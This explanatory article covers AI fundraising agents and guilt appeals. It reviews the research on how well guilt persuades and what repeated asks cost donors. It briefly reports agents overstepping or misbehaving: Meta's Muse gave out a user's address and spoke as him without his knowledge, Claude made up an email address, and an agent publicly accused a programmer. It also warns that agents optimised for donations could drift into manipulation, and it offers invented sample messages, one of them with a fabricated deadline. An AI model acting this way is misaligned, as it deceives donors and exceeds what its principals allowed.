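# Guilt appeals by AI agents that raise money or speak for causes

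## What is a guilt appeal, and how do AI agents come to make one?

A guilt appeal is a message that tries to get someone to act by making them feel they have fallen short of a moral standard. Charities, advertisers, health campaigns and relatives all make such appeals. In the past two years, AI agents have begun asking people for money. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It can look up a donor's record, write to her, read her reply and choose what to send next. Many of the agents that ask for money speak for a charity or a university. Other agents speak for one person who wants something from a stranger. It is hard to say when an agent may make someone feel guilty to win a gift or support, and when doing so is manipulation.

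### Guilt and the feelings near it

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a review of 26 studies, divides a guilt appeal into two parts. The first arouses guilt by leading the reader to find a gap between something she did, or failed to do, and a standard she accepts. The second offers her a way to close the gap, such as an apology, compensation or help for whoever suffered. Without that offer, the message is only a reproach. The act offered is called the reparative action, and in fundraising it is nearly always a gift.

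Whether a reader feels guilty depends on how she explains the bad event to herself. According to Peng and colleagues, people feel guilty most readily when they think they are responsible for the harm and could have prevented it, and when the cause was something changeable, such as a single act. They also feel guiltier towards friends and family than towards strangers. This makes guilt difficult for a charity to use, because most of its donors have not harmed the people it helps and have never met them.

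One way around this difficulty is to appeal to existential guilt, which is guilt about being better off than others without having caused their trouble. Workers who keep their jobs through layoffs feel it, as do survivors of disasters and cancer. An appeal about poverty or climate change can draw on it without accusing anyone. The sender only has to claim that the donor has more than a child in need, which is usually true, whereas an appeal to guilt over something done has to claim that the donor caused the child's trouble, which may well be false.

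Guilt of either sort concerns specific conduct, while shame concerns the whole person or her character. "You let your gift lapse" points to an act, which a donor can reverse. "You are someone who walks away from children" points to her character, which a donation can't repair. A writer can shift between guilt and shame by changing a few words. The studies that Peng and colleagues cite link apologies to guilt but find no such link for shame.

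Empathy means sharing another person's feelings or feeling concern on their behalf. Pity is sorrow at someone's misfortune, felt from more of a distance. Neither involves judging oneself, so readers can pity a hungry child and still believe that they themselves have behaved well. Anticipated regret does involve judging oneself, because it is the expectation of being sorry later about a choice not yet made. "Last chance" messages exploit it. These feelings are hard to separate in practice. Some theorists think that empathy drives existential guilt, and one photograph can set off several of these feelings in one reader and none in another.

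Guilt is warranted when a person has fallen short and the guilt is roughly in proportion to the failing. People also feel guilt they do not deserve. A worker who keeps their job through layoffs, for example, may feel very guilty without being at fault.

### Four roles for an AI that asks

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An AI system can ask for something in any of four roles, which differ in who the principal is and how much a human decides before the message is sent.

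In the simplest role, a human does the asking and AI helps with the wording. JustGiving, a British donation platform, introduced a tool called Story Enhancer in 2023. Someone raising money picks three words for the tone, and the tool rewrites the story on their page. JustGiving's *AI in Fundraising* reports that a fifth of the people who create a page use it, but concedes that generative AI may feel less appropriate when someone is raising money in memory of a loved one. Newer tools also advise on outreach. The coach that GoFundMe (2026) launched in March 2026 drafts titles and stories, and recommends whom to share the page with and when to follow up. JustGiving's own coach, Hope, recommends personalised outreach messages, according to UK Fundraising's *JustGiving launches Hope, the “UK’s first AI Fundraising Coach”* (2026). A human still sends the message under their own name, but the software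 has influenced who hears from them and how often.

A soliciting agent itself asks people for money or support on behalf of a charity or campaign. The best-documented commercial example is the "autonomous fundraiser" from Givzey, an American start-up. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (2024) reported that thirteen institutions, mostly universities, had signed up for an 18-month trial. The agent appeared as a computer-generated person and wrote to donors by text and email. Donors had to opt in, and the institutions made clear that it was not human. In a test that summer with 119 donors to two colleges, William & Mary and the College of Charleston, it brought in 13 gifts worth $3,400, according to Givzey's chief executive, Adam Martel.

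The agent was meant to reach the large majority of donors whom no human fundraiser has time to call. The College of Charleston planned to include people who had given between $25 and $50, and lapsed donors who had given nothing in the past year.

Human control loosened as the trial went on. In 2024, staff at the institutions reviewed what the agent sent. A year later, Susan Lewers of the Illinois Institute of Technology was not approving emails in advance from the university's agent, Scarlet, because she would not read her human staff's emails before they went out either, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025). Scarlet could draw only on approved material. Even so, Lewers had what she called a moment of panic when it made a year-end video and texted it to its whole list before she had watched it. She liked the video. Vezner writes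 in *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising* that the university tells donors Scarlet is not a real person and lets them ask for a human instead. Vezner counted 28 gifts from a list of 709 prospective donors.

The company reported $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025. Givzey (2026) announced in March 2026 that the total had passed $10 million, with a largest single gift of $100,000, and according to Pulse 2.0's *Givzey* it passed $20 million five months later, with 200 partner organisations. These are the company's own figures, and we can't tell from them what the same donors would have given without the agent. Givzey now dates the agent's first gift to October 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 13 gifts the summer before. Perhaps the company doesn't count the early test.

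Blackbaud (2026), a much larger supplier that sells donor databases to charities, followed on 17 March 2026, when it opened its Development Agent to customers in the United States. The charity chooses the agent's name, personality and tone, and lets it email and text donors. In *Agents for Good*, Blackbaud promises requests for "the right amounts at the right times", based on each donor's complete history with the charity. The company also stresses human oversight. In *AI won't fix fundraising*, a sceptical commentary, the fundraiser Phillips cites a reported price of $25,000 to $30,000 a year and notes that the agent can apparently close a donation itself.

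The universities describe mild messages, such as birthday greetings, invitations and news of a research ranking. Such an agent would make a guilt appeal if its principal told it to, but it may not need an instruction. It has a record of when a person stopped giving and some freedom over wording, and its employers judge it largely by the money that comes in. Scarlet also adapts its content to each donor's replies. If reproachful messages drew more gifts, an agent of this kind could start sending more of them without anyone deciding that it should. Nathan Chappell, an executive at the data firm DonorSearch, raised a similar worry in 2024. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a bot that had read every book on psychology and consumer behaviour would not know "the difference between asking someone for money and manipulating someone to give".

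Not every AI agent that asks for donations comes from a vendor. In 2025 AI Village, a public experiment, gave four agents a computer each, a shared chat room open to human visitors, and the task of raising money for a charity of their choice. They ran for about two hours a day over 30 days. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they raised just under $2,000, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, setting up the donation page, running a Twitter account and sending out a press release. It also decided to email thanks to donors because thanks are known to bring in further gifts, but then made up an address to send them to.

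The agents posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to give where it does the most good. Its title, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, appeals to anticipated regret, but the case for the two charities rests on impact information, meaning concrete facts about what a gift or act achieves. The agents wrote that vitamin A supplements cost about $1 per child per year and cut child mortality by up to 24%. By the time of the post, 17 people had given to one campaign and 9 to the other.

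That result is weak evidence about persuasion. When AI Village repeated the exercise with far more capable models, the models raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), AI Village's organisers explain that the main donors in 2025 had been people watching the experiment, and that fewer were watching the second time. The rules had also changed. In *$320 Raised for MSF!* (2026), one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mentions that the human organisers had restricted unsolicited outreach to people.

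A personal agent acts for one user and speaks to others on that user's behalf. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address, and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer arrived at night (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). Muse made no plea, but the buyer was exchanging messages with software that spoke as somebody else. An agent that can haggle over a keyboard can also plead for a refund or for more time to pay the rent. Li (2026), in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, mentions an agent that escalated a dispute with an insurance company, after which the insurer reopened its investigation.

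Some products combine two of these roles. My AIngel invites people to train a personal AI that raises money around the clock for a cause they love, so the AI speaks for both its user and a charity.

Finally, an agent may start asking without being told to by its principal. Clear cases are scarce, but Willison (2026) recorded that in February 2026 an agent published a blog post accusing a volunteer programmer of prejudice after he turned down its code. Outsiders may also suggest the idea to an agent. That same month, the website Anna's Archive briefly asked visiting AI agents for a donation if they could pay or were "capable of human persuasion", according to UK Fundraising's *AI and fundraising* (2026).

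### An invented case

This example is made up. Ruth lives in England and used to give £10 a month to a children's charity that runs breakfast clubs in schools. A breakfast costs the charity 50p, so her monthly gift paid for twenty breakfasts, enough for one child for about a month of school. After she had been giving for three years, her employer cut her hours. She cancelled the direct debit through her bank and gave no reason.

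Six weeks later the charity's soliciting agent writes to her. It has her giving record and may choose its own wording. It has also inferred that she has a new baby, based on the hours at which she now opens her email and a link she followed about infant feeding. The inference is correct, but she has never told the charity about the baby. The charity pools its donations, so nobody there could identify a child who missed breakfast when Ruth's money stopped. If she answers, she can set up a new direct debit in the same conversation. Civil Society's *UK’s first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell* (2026) describes a donor doing much the same through an AI assistant in a live test.

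The agent could send any of four messages.

(A) "Dear Ruth, over three years your gifts paid for about 720 breakfasts. £10 a month still buys twenty. If you would like to start again, you can do so here."

(B) "Dear Ruth, Callum is seven. Before our club opened at his school, he came in most mornings without having eaten, and by ten o'clock his teacher could tell. We need to fund the club for the spring term. Could you give £10 a month again?"

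(C) "Dear Ruth, because you stopped, a child went without. You can put that right today by restarting your £10."

(D) "Dear Ruth, now that you have a little one of your own, you know what it is to hear a child cry for food. Our breakfast list closes at midnight tonight. Please don't leave another mother's child off it."

Message A consists of impact information and a request. Message B is true except for the boy's name, which the charity has changed. It invites empathy, and perhaps pity. Ruth might feel some existential guilt when she reads it, since she has had breakfast, but it doesn't accuse her of anything. Message C is a guilt appeal with both parts. It attributes a harm to something she did, and it offers the gift as repair. Message D doesn't accuse her of anything either. It works on her feelings as a new mother and on the contrast between her child and another woman's, and it hurries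 her with a list and a midnight deadline that the agent invented.

All four messages ask Ruth for the same £10 a month, for a cause she chose and supported for three years. Which of them may the agent send, and how do those differ from the others?

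## Do guilt appeals work, and when do they backfire?

If message C brought in no more money than message A, the charity would have little reason to accuse Ruth of anything. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested guilt appeals for more than thirty years, nearly always with messages written by people. On average the appeals work a little, but some work well and others mostly annoy people. Only a few of the experiments involved a real gift.

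### From accusation to gift

When Ruth reads message C, she first has to decide whether a child really went without breakfast and whether that is her fault. She may accept the charge, or she may think that her employer cut her hours, or that a charity with many donors doesn't take away a child's breakfast over £10. She has a reason to feel guilty only if she accepts at least part of the charge.

If she does feel guilty, she will want to be rid of the feeling. *How guilt leads to reparation?* (Graton and Ric, 2017) reports a series of experiments in which guilty people paid more attention to subtle cues about making amends and viewed those cues more favourably. Message C is less subtle, because it asks her to restart her £10. If she agrees, she has repaired the harm as the charity described it, and the guilt should ease.

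She can also relieve her guilt without giving, by deleting the email or deciding that the charity exaggerates. Peng and colleagues expect readers to avoid a guilt appeal like this when it offers no remedy, or when they doubt that the remedy would undo the harm. Or she can get angry with the charity for trying to make her feel bad, and blame it instead of herself. A fundraiser who looks only at the day's donations can't tell angry readers from those who dismissed the appeal, since neither group gives, but the two groups may respond very differently to the next email.

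### A small average effect

Peng and colleagues pooled 127 effects from 26 studies with 7,512 participants. Each study compared a guilt appeal with a neutral condition. The average effect was g = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.28. Including two extreme results that the team left out would have raised the average to 0.24.

The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.19 means that the average person who saw the guilt appeal scored higher than about 57% of the people who didn't. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the appeal would have the higher score about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If 10 readers in 100 would give after a neutral message, an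 effect of this size would raise that to about 14.

The results varied far more than chance would explain. Real differences in effect, rather than sampling error, account for 91% of the variation between them (a measure called I²). Peng and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.24, or a standard deviation of about 0.49, which is more than twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them are below zero. So a charity that knows only the average can't be confident that its appeal will help.

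The pool also mixes outcomes that a charity would want to keep apart:

| What the researchers measured | Number of effects | Average g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guilt | 18 | 0.46 |
| Motivation | 2 | 0.33 |
| Intention to act | 31 | 0.29 |
| Behaviour | 14 | 0.16 |
| Attitude | 33 | 0.14 |
| Thoughts and beliefs | 20 | −0.01 |
| Emotions other than guilt | 9 | −0.05 |

The 0.19 figure includes effects on guilt itself, which raise it even though feeling guilty isn't the same as being persuaded, and effects on beliefs and other emotions, which lower it. Guilt appeals also changed what people intended to do more than what they did. Charities care most about behaviour, where the effect was 0.16. An effect of that size would raise the number of givers from 10 in 100 to about 13, but the estimate rests on only 14 effects. Peng and colleagues also had no separate category for charity fundraising.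 Of the 127 effects, 62 came from environmental topics and 31 from education. Most of the studies recruited participants through universities, and the average participant was under 29, unlike the people on most charities' mailing lists.

The figure may be slightly too high. The 16 effects from unpublished work, such as theses, averaged 0.01, against 0.22 for published work. But this gap was not statistically significant after adjustment, and the usual statistical tests showed no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Peng and colleagues also had to drop 20 articles that contained no usable statistics.

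The result of a meta-analysis depends heavily on which studies it includes. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* (2018), Xu and Guo combined eight health studies with 2,061 participants and found a correlation of .49, which is very large for this field. Peng and colleagues found an average effect of −0.01 for health, based on four effects in two studies. They point out that several of Xu and Guo's studies tried to change something other than guilt, such as beliefs about what is normal, and that their own analysis counted more kinds of outcome. Even leaving aside how much results varied between studies (I²), it would be unwise to rely much on either number.

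### Blame, repair and time

Peng and colleagues found that appeals that only described the harm, like message B, had an average effect of 0.36 (48 effects), compared with 0.08 (79 effects) for appeals that held the reader responsible, like message C. When they controlled for other features of the appeals, the estimated gap was 0.28 and only marginally significant. The confidence interval ranged from a 0.60 advantage for only describing the harm to a slight advantage for blame.

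Appeals that blamed the reader had an average effect of 0.08, which means the typical one did almost nothing. *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, a summary from Peng's own university, Washington State, says that blaming the reader "can backfire". It no doubt sometimes does, given how much the results varied, but the average effect was not negative.

This is surprising, because most theories of guilt start from a sense of responsibility. Peng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may respond to a broader feeling that they ought to help, which is closer to existential guilt, and they may feel this more readily when nobody forces it on them. Readers may also dispute the blame. Someone can agree that she caused a bad outcome and still think she had a good reason. A message that blames her invites her to come up with such a reason, and Ruth already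 has one.

Peng and colleagues were comparing different experiments, so the appeals that blamed readers may also have differed in topic, audience or outcome. They describe an experiment by Chang in which the message blamed buyers of ordinary printers for pollution and urged them to buy greener ones. If an appeal like that does worse than an appeal about hungry children, blame may not be the cause. A charity could learn more by sending messages B and C to random halves of the same list of lapsed donors.

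Peng and colleagues also advise against stressing that the reader could have controlled the cause, but their evidence for this is thin. The raw averages were 0.18 with such a claim and 0.22 without it. They call the adjusted difference significant, but its confidence interval (−2.54 to 2.24) includes zero.

Reviews of moral messages in general give some support to the advice about blame. In *Forced to Face the Truth*, Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues analysed more than 400 studies of moral reminders, messages that bring moral considerations to people's attention. The average effect was 0.24, and 12% of the studies showed a significant backfire. Reminders about the consequences of an act were particularly effective, and reminders about what one is expected to do were more likely to backfire. Message A is almost entirely about consequences. A 2026 meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues, described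 in the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact especially when combined with social norms*, found that moral appeals affect behaviour more when combined with social norms. This may not conflict with the finding about expectations, because a social norm can concern what other people do as well as what one ought to do.

Message C does follow one piece of standard advice by offering a reparative action. In Peng and colleagues' pool, appeals with such an offer averaged 0.22 and appeals without one averaged −0.20. However, only three studies left the offer out, and the difference was no longer significant once the team controlled for the other factors. The advice still makes sense, but these results give it little extra support.

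Guilt also fades. The average effect was 0.21 when researchers measured it immediately, 0.13 within a week, and −0.03 after more than a week, although the last figure comes from two effects in a single study. Short-lived guilt is useful when the money can be taken on the spot, as Ruth's agent can do, but much less useful for a monthly direct debit, because Ruth can cancel one as easily as she did before.

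### More guilt, but no more persuasion

Turner and Rains, in *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), looked at what happens as guilt appeals become more intense. Some earlier researchers thought persuasion rises steadily with intensity, and others thought it rises to a point and then falls. Across 24 comparisons, more intense appeals made people feel guiltier (a correlation of .29). They also made people angrier (a correlation of .24 across the eight comparisons that measured anger). In the units Peng and colleagues use, those are gaps of roughly 0.6 and 0.5, so the appeals produced nearly as much anger as guilt.

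Experiments in which the appeal aroused a lot of guilt found no larger change in attitudes or intentions than experiments in which it aroused little. Neither a straight line nor a curve fitted the relationship between guilt and persuasion.

Peng and colleagues' finding that guilt appeals persuade slightly is compatible with this. They compared guilt appeals with neutral messages and excluded seven articles whose experiments only compared levels or types of guilt. Their 0.19 is therefore an estimate of how much more persuasive a message becomes when it appeals to guilt at all. Turner and Rains asked whether arousing more guilt makes a message more persuasive. A guilt appeal could easily persuade better than a neutral message even if arousing more guilt didn't make it more persuasive.

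Besides, a guilt appeal can persuade people for reasons other than guilt. Ruth also learns from Message C that children are going without breakfast and that £10 a month would help. She might feel guilty but give because of that information, or because she feels sorry for the child.

Anger might also cancel out whatever guilt achieves. When Turner and Rains included anger in the analysis, guilt still predicted nothing, but they had only eight cases. A comparison across a couple of dozen experiments that each measured guilt differently might also miss a real relationship. Turner and Rains got the same result with a second measure, which took account of the length of each experiment's scale.

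*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster and colleagues, 2016) combined 47 effects and found that people who felt guilty were more likely to do what someone asked of them. The correlation was .26, equivalent to a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations, which is well over twice the effect of a guilt appeal. Turner and Rains explain that the guilt in these studies was already present before the request. Peng and colleagues caution that people who have just done something wrong may comply for reasons other than guilt. Even so, the contrast suggests that guilt can move people to help, but that it is much less effective when the person asking for help is also trying to make them feel guilty. If Ruth already feels bad about cancelling, a plain request might benefit from that guilt without giving her anyone to be angry with.

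### Anger and suspicion

Reactance is resistance to a message that seems to threaten the reader's freedom to choose. Pressure to comply can trigger it, according to Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017). Consumers who feel it often ignore a pushy advertisement or rebel against it, and they think less of the sender.

Graton, Ric and Gonzalez's *Reparation or reactance?* (2015) reports four experiments on how guilt and reactance interact to influence environmental attitudes and behaviour. The guilt was incidental, meaning that it came from something unrelated to the request. Guilt made people act in a more environmentally friendly way when they had a suggestion for making amends, but the effect reversed when the suggestion was too blatant. This may help explain why the benefit of offering a reparative action is so hard to establish from the pooled data. An offer that guilty readers notice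 for themselves could help, while a blatant one that they feel obliged to accept, such as "You can put that right today by restarting your £10", could do the opposite.

Intense guilt appeals can cause similar problems. Coulter and Pinto (1995), in *Guilt Appeals in Advertising*, showed advertisements with a low, moderate or high level of guilt to 60 working mothers, whom advertisers often try to make feel guilty. The moderate advertisements aroused the most guilt. As the level rose, the mothers thought worse of the advertisements, the brands and the companies' motives, largely because the stronger advertisements made them angry. The sample was small, and the researchers measured intentions to buy, not purchases. But Peng and colleagues mention a similar result from O'Keefe, who compared five studies in 2000 and found that more explicit guilt appeals persuaded people less, with a correlation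 of −.26.

Singh, Crisafulli and Quamina (2019), in *How Intensity of Cause-Related Marketing Guilt Appeals Influences Consumers*, studied companies that advertise their support for a good cause. They showed 250 British consumers one-minute videos about child hunger and childhood cancer. The high-guilt videos had starving children and dramatic language, while the low-guilt videos focused on children beating cancer, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Guilt* (2019). Viewers of the high-guilt videos thought less of the company and doubted its commitment to the cause. But videos of children beating cancer are also more hopeful, which may be why the low-guilt videos did better.

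Charities may get more leeway to use guilt than companies, which have an obvious ulterior motive when they make people feel guilty to sell them something. There is some evidence that stronger guilt makes a non-profit's advertisement more persuasive even where it makes a commercial one less so. The anger that Coulter and Pinto found among working mothers may therefore not fully carry over to an appeal for a breakfast club.

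Strong appeals can also arouse shame. Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes an experiment in which Turner asked people to read an advertisement for STD testing. The headline was a multiple-choice question about what or who would give the reader's partner a disease, and the wording of the answers aroused either guilt or shame. People resisted the shame version more than the guilt version.

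The effects of suspicion are harder to predict than those of anger. Perceived manipulative intent is a reader's belief, rightly or wrongly, that the sender is trying to manipulate her. Hibbert, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Guilt appeals*, showed people a charity advertisement and surveyed them about it. The respondents had all given to charity before, according to the International Centre for Behavioural Business Research's *Guilt Appeal and Charitable Giving*. Those who perceived more manipulative intent felt less guilty, as did those who were sceptical of advertising in general. Those who thought well of the charity felt guiltier. The guiltier people felt, the more they intended to give.

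Hibbert and colleagues also found that, apart from its effect through guilt, perceived manipulative intent went with a stronger intention to donate. This contrasts with the evidence so far, which suggests that looking manipulative hurts a charity's fundraising. The reason is unclear. The most powerful advertisements may strike people as both manipulative and moving, or regular donors may forgive a charity its tactics when they like the cause. A survey of this kind can't show whether the perception or the intention came first. Still, if people sometimes give to a charity that they believe is manipulating them, its income is a poor measure of whether they think it treated them fairly, and an agent that learned only from donations would not find out.

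### Who measured real gifts

Most of this evidence is about what people said they would do. Hibbert and colleagues measured intentions to donate. Coulter and Pinto measured intentions to buy, as did Singh and colleagues. Turner and Rains pooled attitudes and intentions, as did Xu and Guo. *Reparation or reactance?* also covers behaviour, but only environmental behaviour.

Lwin and Phau's *The role of guilt appeals on donation behavior* measured actual donations. It used an advertisement for the charity World Vision and found that existential guilt, or guilt about one's own good fortune, was associated with giving. Whether people thought the advertisement was trying to manipulate them did not alter that link. Their 2014 paper, *An exploratory study of existential guilt appeals in charitable advertisements*, used a television advertisement and measured intentions to donate. Again, perceived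 manipulative intent did not alter the link with existential guilt. A better opinion of the charity was associated with stronger intentions to give, but not with actual donations, so a researcher who relied on intentions would have overestimated the value of being liked. Neither study shows that guilt caused the giving, since people who feel guilty about their good fortune may be more generous anyway.

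The best recent test is *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful?* (Bechtoldt, Keller and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 301 students at a laboratory in Mainz, Germany. Nearly all had €10 to spend, €4 for turning up and €6 for counting zeros in grids. Each student then watched one of four videos, which lasted about four minutes. One covered the human causes of climate change and was meant to arouse guilt, another covered its consequences and was meant to arouse anxiety, and a third covered the prospects of limiting it and was meant to arouse hope. A control group watched a video about the reflection of sunlight. The students then decided how much to give to a tree-planting project in Germany and how much to one in Central America, and the researchers carried out one of the two decisions, chosen at random.

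Of the students who saw the guilt video, 71% donated, compared with 61% after the anxiety video, 60% in the control group and 56% after the hope video. Including those who gave nothing, students gave an average of €2.89 after the guilt video, €2.36 in the control group, €2.02 after the anxiety video and €1.68 after the hope video. The clearest difference was that students gave more after the guilt video than after the hope video. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments.

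For a charity deciding whether to use guilt at all, the comparison with the control group matters more, but its result is only suggestive. The raw difference was not significant. After adjustment for factors such as past donations and beliefs about what others would give, the guilt video raised the chance of giving by 14 percentage points (p = 0.065). With about 75 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 18 to 20 points. Among the students who gave, guilt did not clearly change the size of the gift, while hope reduced it by €0.96 and anxiety by €0.76.

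The guilt video was also fairly gentle. It addressed both the viewer's own responsibility and everyone's, and it raised the students' average guilt only from 58.0 to 64.5 on a 100-point scale. The hope video reduced guilt from 62.8 to 49.4, and perhaps the students who watched it gave less because it reassured them. Bechtoldt and colleagues acknowledge that their videos conveyed information as well as emotion, so a student may have given because of what she learned about how humans cause climate change, not because of how she felt. They also mention an earlier experiment by Ibanez and Roussel in which shame and sadness both reduced donations to an environmental charity, which is another reason not to treat unpleasant feelings as interchangeable.

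The students reported their feelings again after deciding what to give. Guilt had fallen significantly only among those who gave. Four weeks later the donors' guilt was still lower, although only 34% of donors and 24% of non-donors answered the follow-up survey. The drop in guilt is consistent with people giving partly to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. A charity that wants to use guilt to get a second gift will therefore have to make its donors feel guilty again.

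## What does being asked too often or too hard cost donors and charities?

Suppose Ruth restarts her £10 donation only because the agent keeps replying and paying is the quickest way to end the conversation. That day, the charity's records will look the same as if she had been glad to give. But Ruth is £10 poorer and wishes the agent had never written, and she may delete the next message or leave the mailing list. Economists have tried to measure both this kind of discomfort and the later gifts that charities lose.

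### Gifts that leave the giver worse off

If people know when a fundraiser is coming, those who enjoy giving should try to be home, and those who give only because it is unpleasant to refuse should try to be out. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used this difference in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* to find out why people give at the door. In 2008 they sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, on behalf of either a respected local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some households got no warning, some found a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want a visit.

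Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box by nearly a quarter. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but the flyer with the box cut the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital, from a base of 7%, and by 40% for the other charity, from a base of 5%. Almost all the lost gifts were $10 or less. If people had only disliked talking to a stranger, some should have given by post or online instead, but just one of the 7,668 households did. The effect of the box rests on only a few dozen gifts, because only 1,070 households received that flyer, according to the experiment's registry entry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*.

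DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated the dollar value of the pressure people feel when they refuse. In their model, a person who opens the door may get some satisfaction from giving, but she also feels pressure, which is greatest if she gives nothing and falls steadily to zero at $10, the median gift. To express this pressure in dollars, the team needed to know how much money it takes to make people stay in or go out, so they also offered 11,900 households between nothing and $10 to answer a survey. The model fitted best when the pressure of refusing was equivalent to losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity. Someone who gave the hospital $5 would still feel about half the pressure of refusing.

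On these estimates, the hospital's campaign left the average household $1.10 worse off and the little-known charity's left it 44 cents worse off, even after counting the pleasure of those who liked giving. About three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but some of them gave more than they wanted to, and only about half of all donors were better off for the visit. The hospital did more harm than the other charity because people found it harder to refuse. An appeal for a children's breakfast club might do similar harm for the same reason.

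The exact figures depend on the model. Under a different assumption about how generosity varies between people, the cost of refusing the hospital falls to $2.42 and the average loss to 70 cents. None of the versions the team tried turned the loss into a gain.

A campaign that leaves donors worse off may still be worth running if the money does enough good. After paying its fundraisers, the hospital would have kept 24 cents per household, so each dollar had to do about $4.50 worth of good to make up for what the households lost. When asking costs less, each dollar raised has to do less good. With no wages to pay, the hospital would have kept 72 cents per household, and each dollar would have needed to do only about $1.50 worth of good. In the model, the tick box also halved the average household's loss, to 56 cents, and slightly raised the hospital's net income, because fundraisers no longer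 spent time on people who didn't want to see them.

Some people will walk further to avoid being asked for money. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, worked with the Salvation Army, whose volunteers ring bells outside American shops before Christmas. For four days in December 2009, bell-ringers stood at one or both main entrances to a supermarket near Boston. Sometimes they rang without speaking and avoided eye contact. At other times they tried to catch each shopper's eye, wished them a merry Christmas and said "please give today".

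Speaking to shoppers raised donations by 45% to 69%, but it also drove people away. When only one main door had a bell-ringer who spoke, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in or out another way. Hardly anyone avoided a silent bell-ringer. A charity that counted only donations would miss this avoidance and conclude that speaking was simply better.

Andreoni and colleagues think many of the people who walked round were generous and knew that a personal request would move them to give more than they had planned, much as a dieter stays out of a bakery. They don't think these people were selfish, since a selfish person can easily ignore a bell-ringer. A shopper who gives in a rush of sympathy may feel good about it at the time and only later wish she had kept to her budget. This differs a little from the Chicago model, in which the request itself is unpleasant and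 giving brings relief. Both explanations fit what happened at the supermarket.

The team also roughly estimated what the requests cost shoppers, based on people's willingness to walk about 70 feet out of their way. The estimated cost to those who refused or avoided the bell-ringers was almost as large as the sum in the kettles. The team acknowledge flaws in the experiment. They had overlooked a third door that shoppers were using, the 17,622 passings they counted fell into only 16 blocks of time, and at first they had no period without a bell-ringer for comparison. They later counted shoppers on days when nobody was asking, and a replication elsewhere also found that people avoided the spoken request.

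### One more email

Deleting an email is easier than refusing someone at the door, and DellaVigna and colleagues expected social pressure to explain less of what people give by post. An agent that writes to Ruth may therefore put less pressure on her than a fundraiser on her doorstep. But Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, found that even a polite reminder has a downside. In May 2013 DanChurchAid, a Danish charity, emailed 17,391 past donors for the study, asking for money for poor children in Africa. A week later, it sent half of them a reminder with no new information, leaving out anyone who had already given or unsubscribed.

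In the group that received the reminder, 0.53% gave, compared with 0.35% in the group that didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100. The effect on unsubscribing was much clearer, with 3.67% of the reminder group leaving the mailing list, compared with 2.14% of the other group. The groups were almost equal in size, and the reminder group had 16 more donors and 132 more people who unsubscribed, or about eight for each extra donor.

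People unsubscribed partly to avoid future emails. In a second experiment, in 2015, the charity told some donors to expect only one email in the next three months and told others that it wrote about once a month. Of those promised fewer emails, 0.30% unsubscribed within three days, compared with 0.49% of the others. The promise made no difference to giving, and it may mostly have delayed the departures. When another email arrived four weeks later, 90 people unsubscribed from the group with the promise and 70 from the comparison group, for totals of 134 and 141 over both emails. One reason people gave for leaving was "I decide myself, when I want to give".

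Damgaard and Gravert estimate that each email costs a recipient 12.95 kroner ($2.35) in annoyance, guilt and time, which seems high for something that can be deleted in a second. Their model assumes that every email costs every subscriber the same, whether or not they open it, and that annoyed people stay on the list because they value being reminded when they feel generous. Many probably stay because they ignore the emails or never get round to unsubscribing. If so, the true cost is lower.

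In the model, each person who gives gains an estimated 723 kroner, but only about 1.5% of recipients give in a month, so the average recipient loses 1.69 kroner per email. This average loss would disappear if the benefit to givers were just 15% higher. The charity gains about 1 krone per recipient after subtracting the gifts it will lose from people who unsubscribe. In the published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2018) report that leaving out the hidden costs makes the benefit to donors look ten times too large and can hide a loss to the charity.

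### What people mean by donor fatigue

People use "donor fatigue" for at least three things. A donor may give less to the charity that keeps asking her, or less to charity altogether. Or she may become emotionally exhausted, so that appeals no longer move her or she can't bear to read them. A charity could see the first in its accounts while the donor gave just as much elsewhere, and an exhausted donor might keep up a direct debit for years.

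The best evidence on giving comes from the Netherlands, where Donkers, van Diepen and Franses persuaded five large charities to combine their records for *Do Charities Get More when They Ask More Often?* (2010). In the last week of March 2007, the charities sent 17,094 letters on top of their normal schedules. The researchers randomly chose which past donors received these letters and how many each received, up to one from each charity the person already supported.

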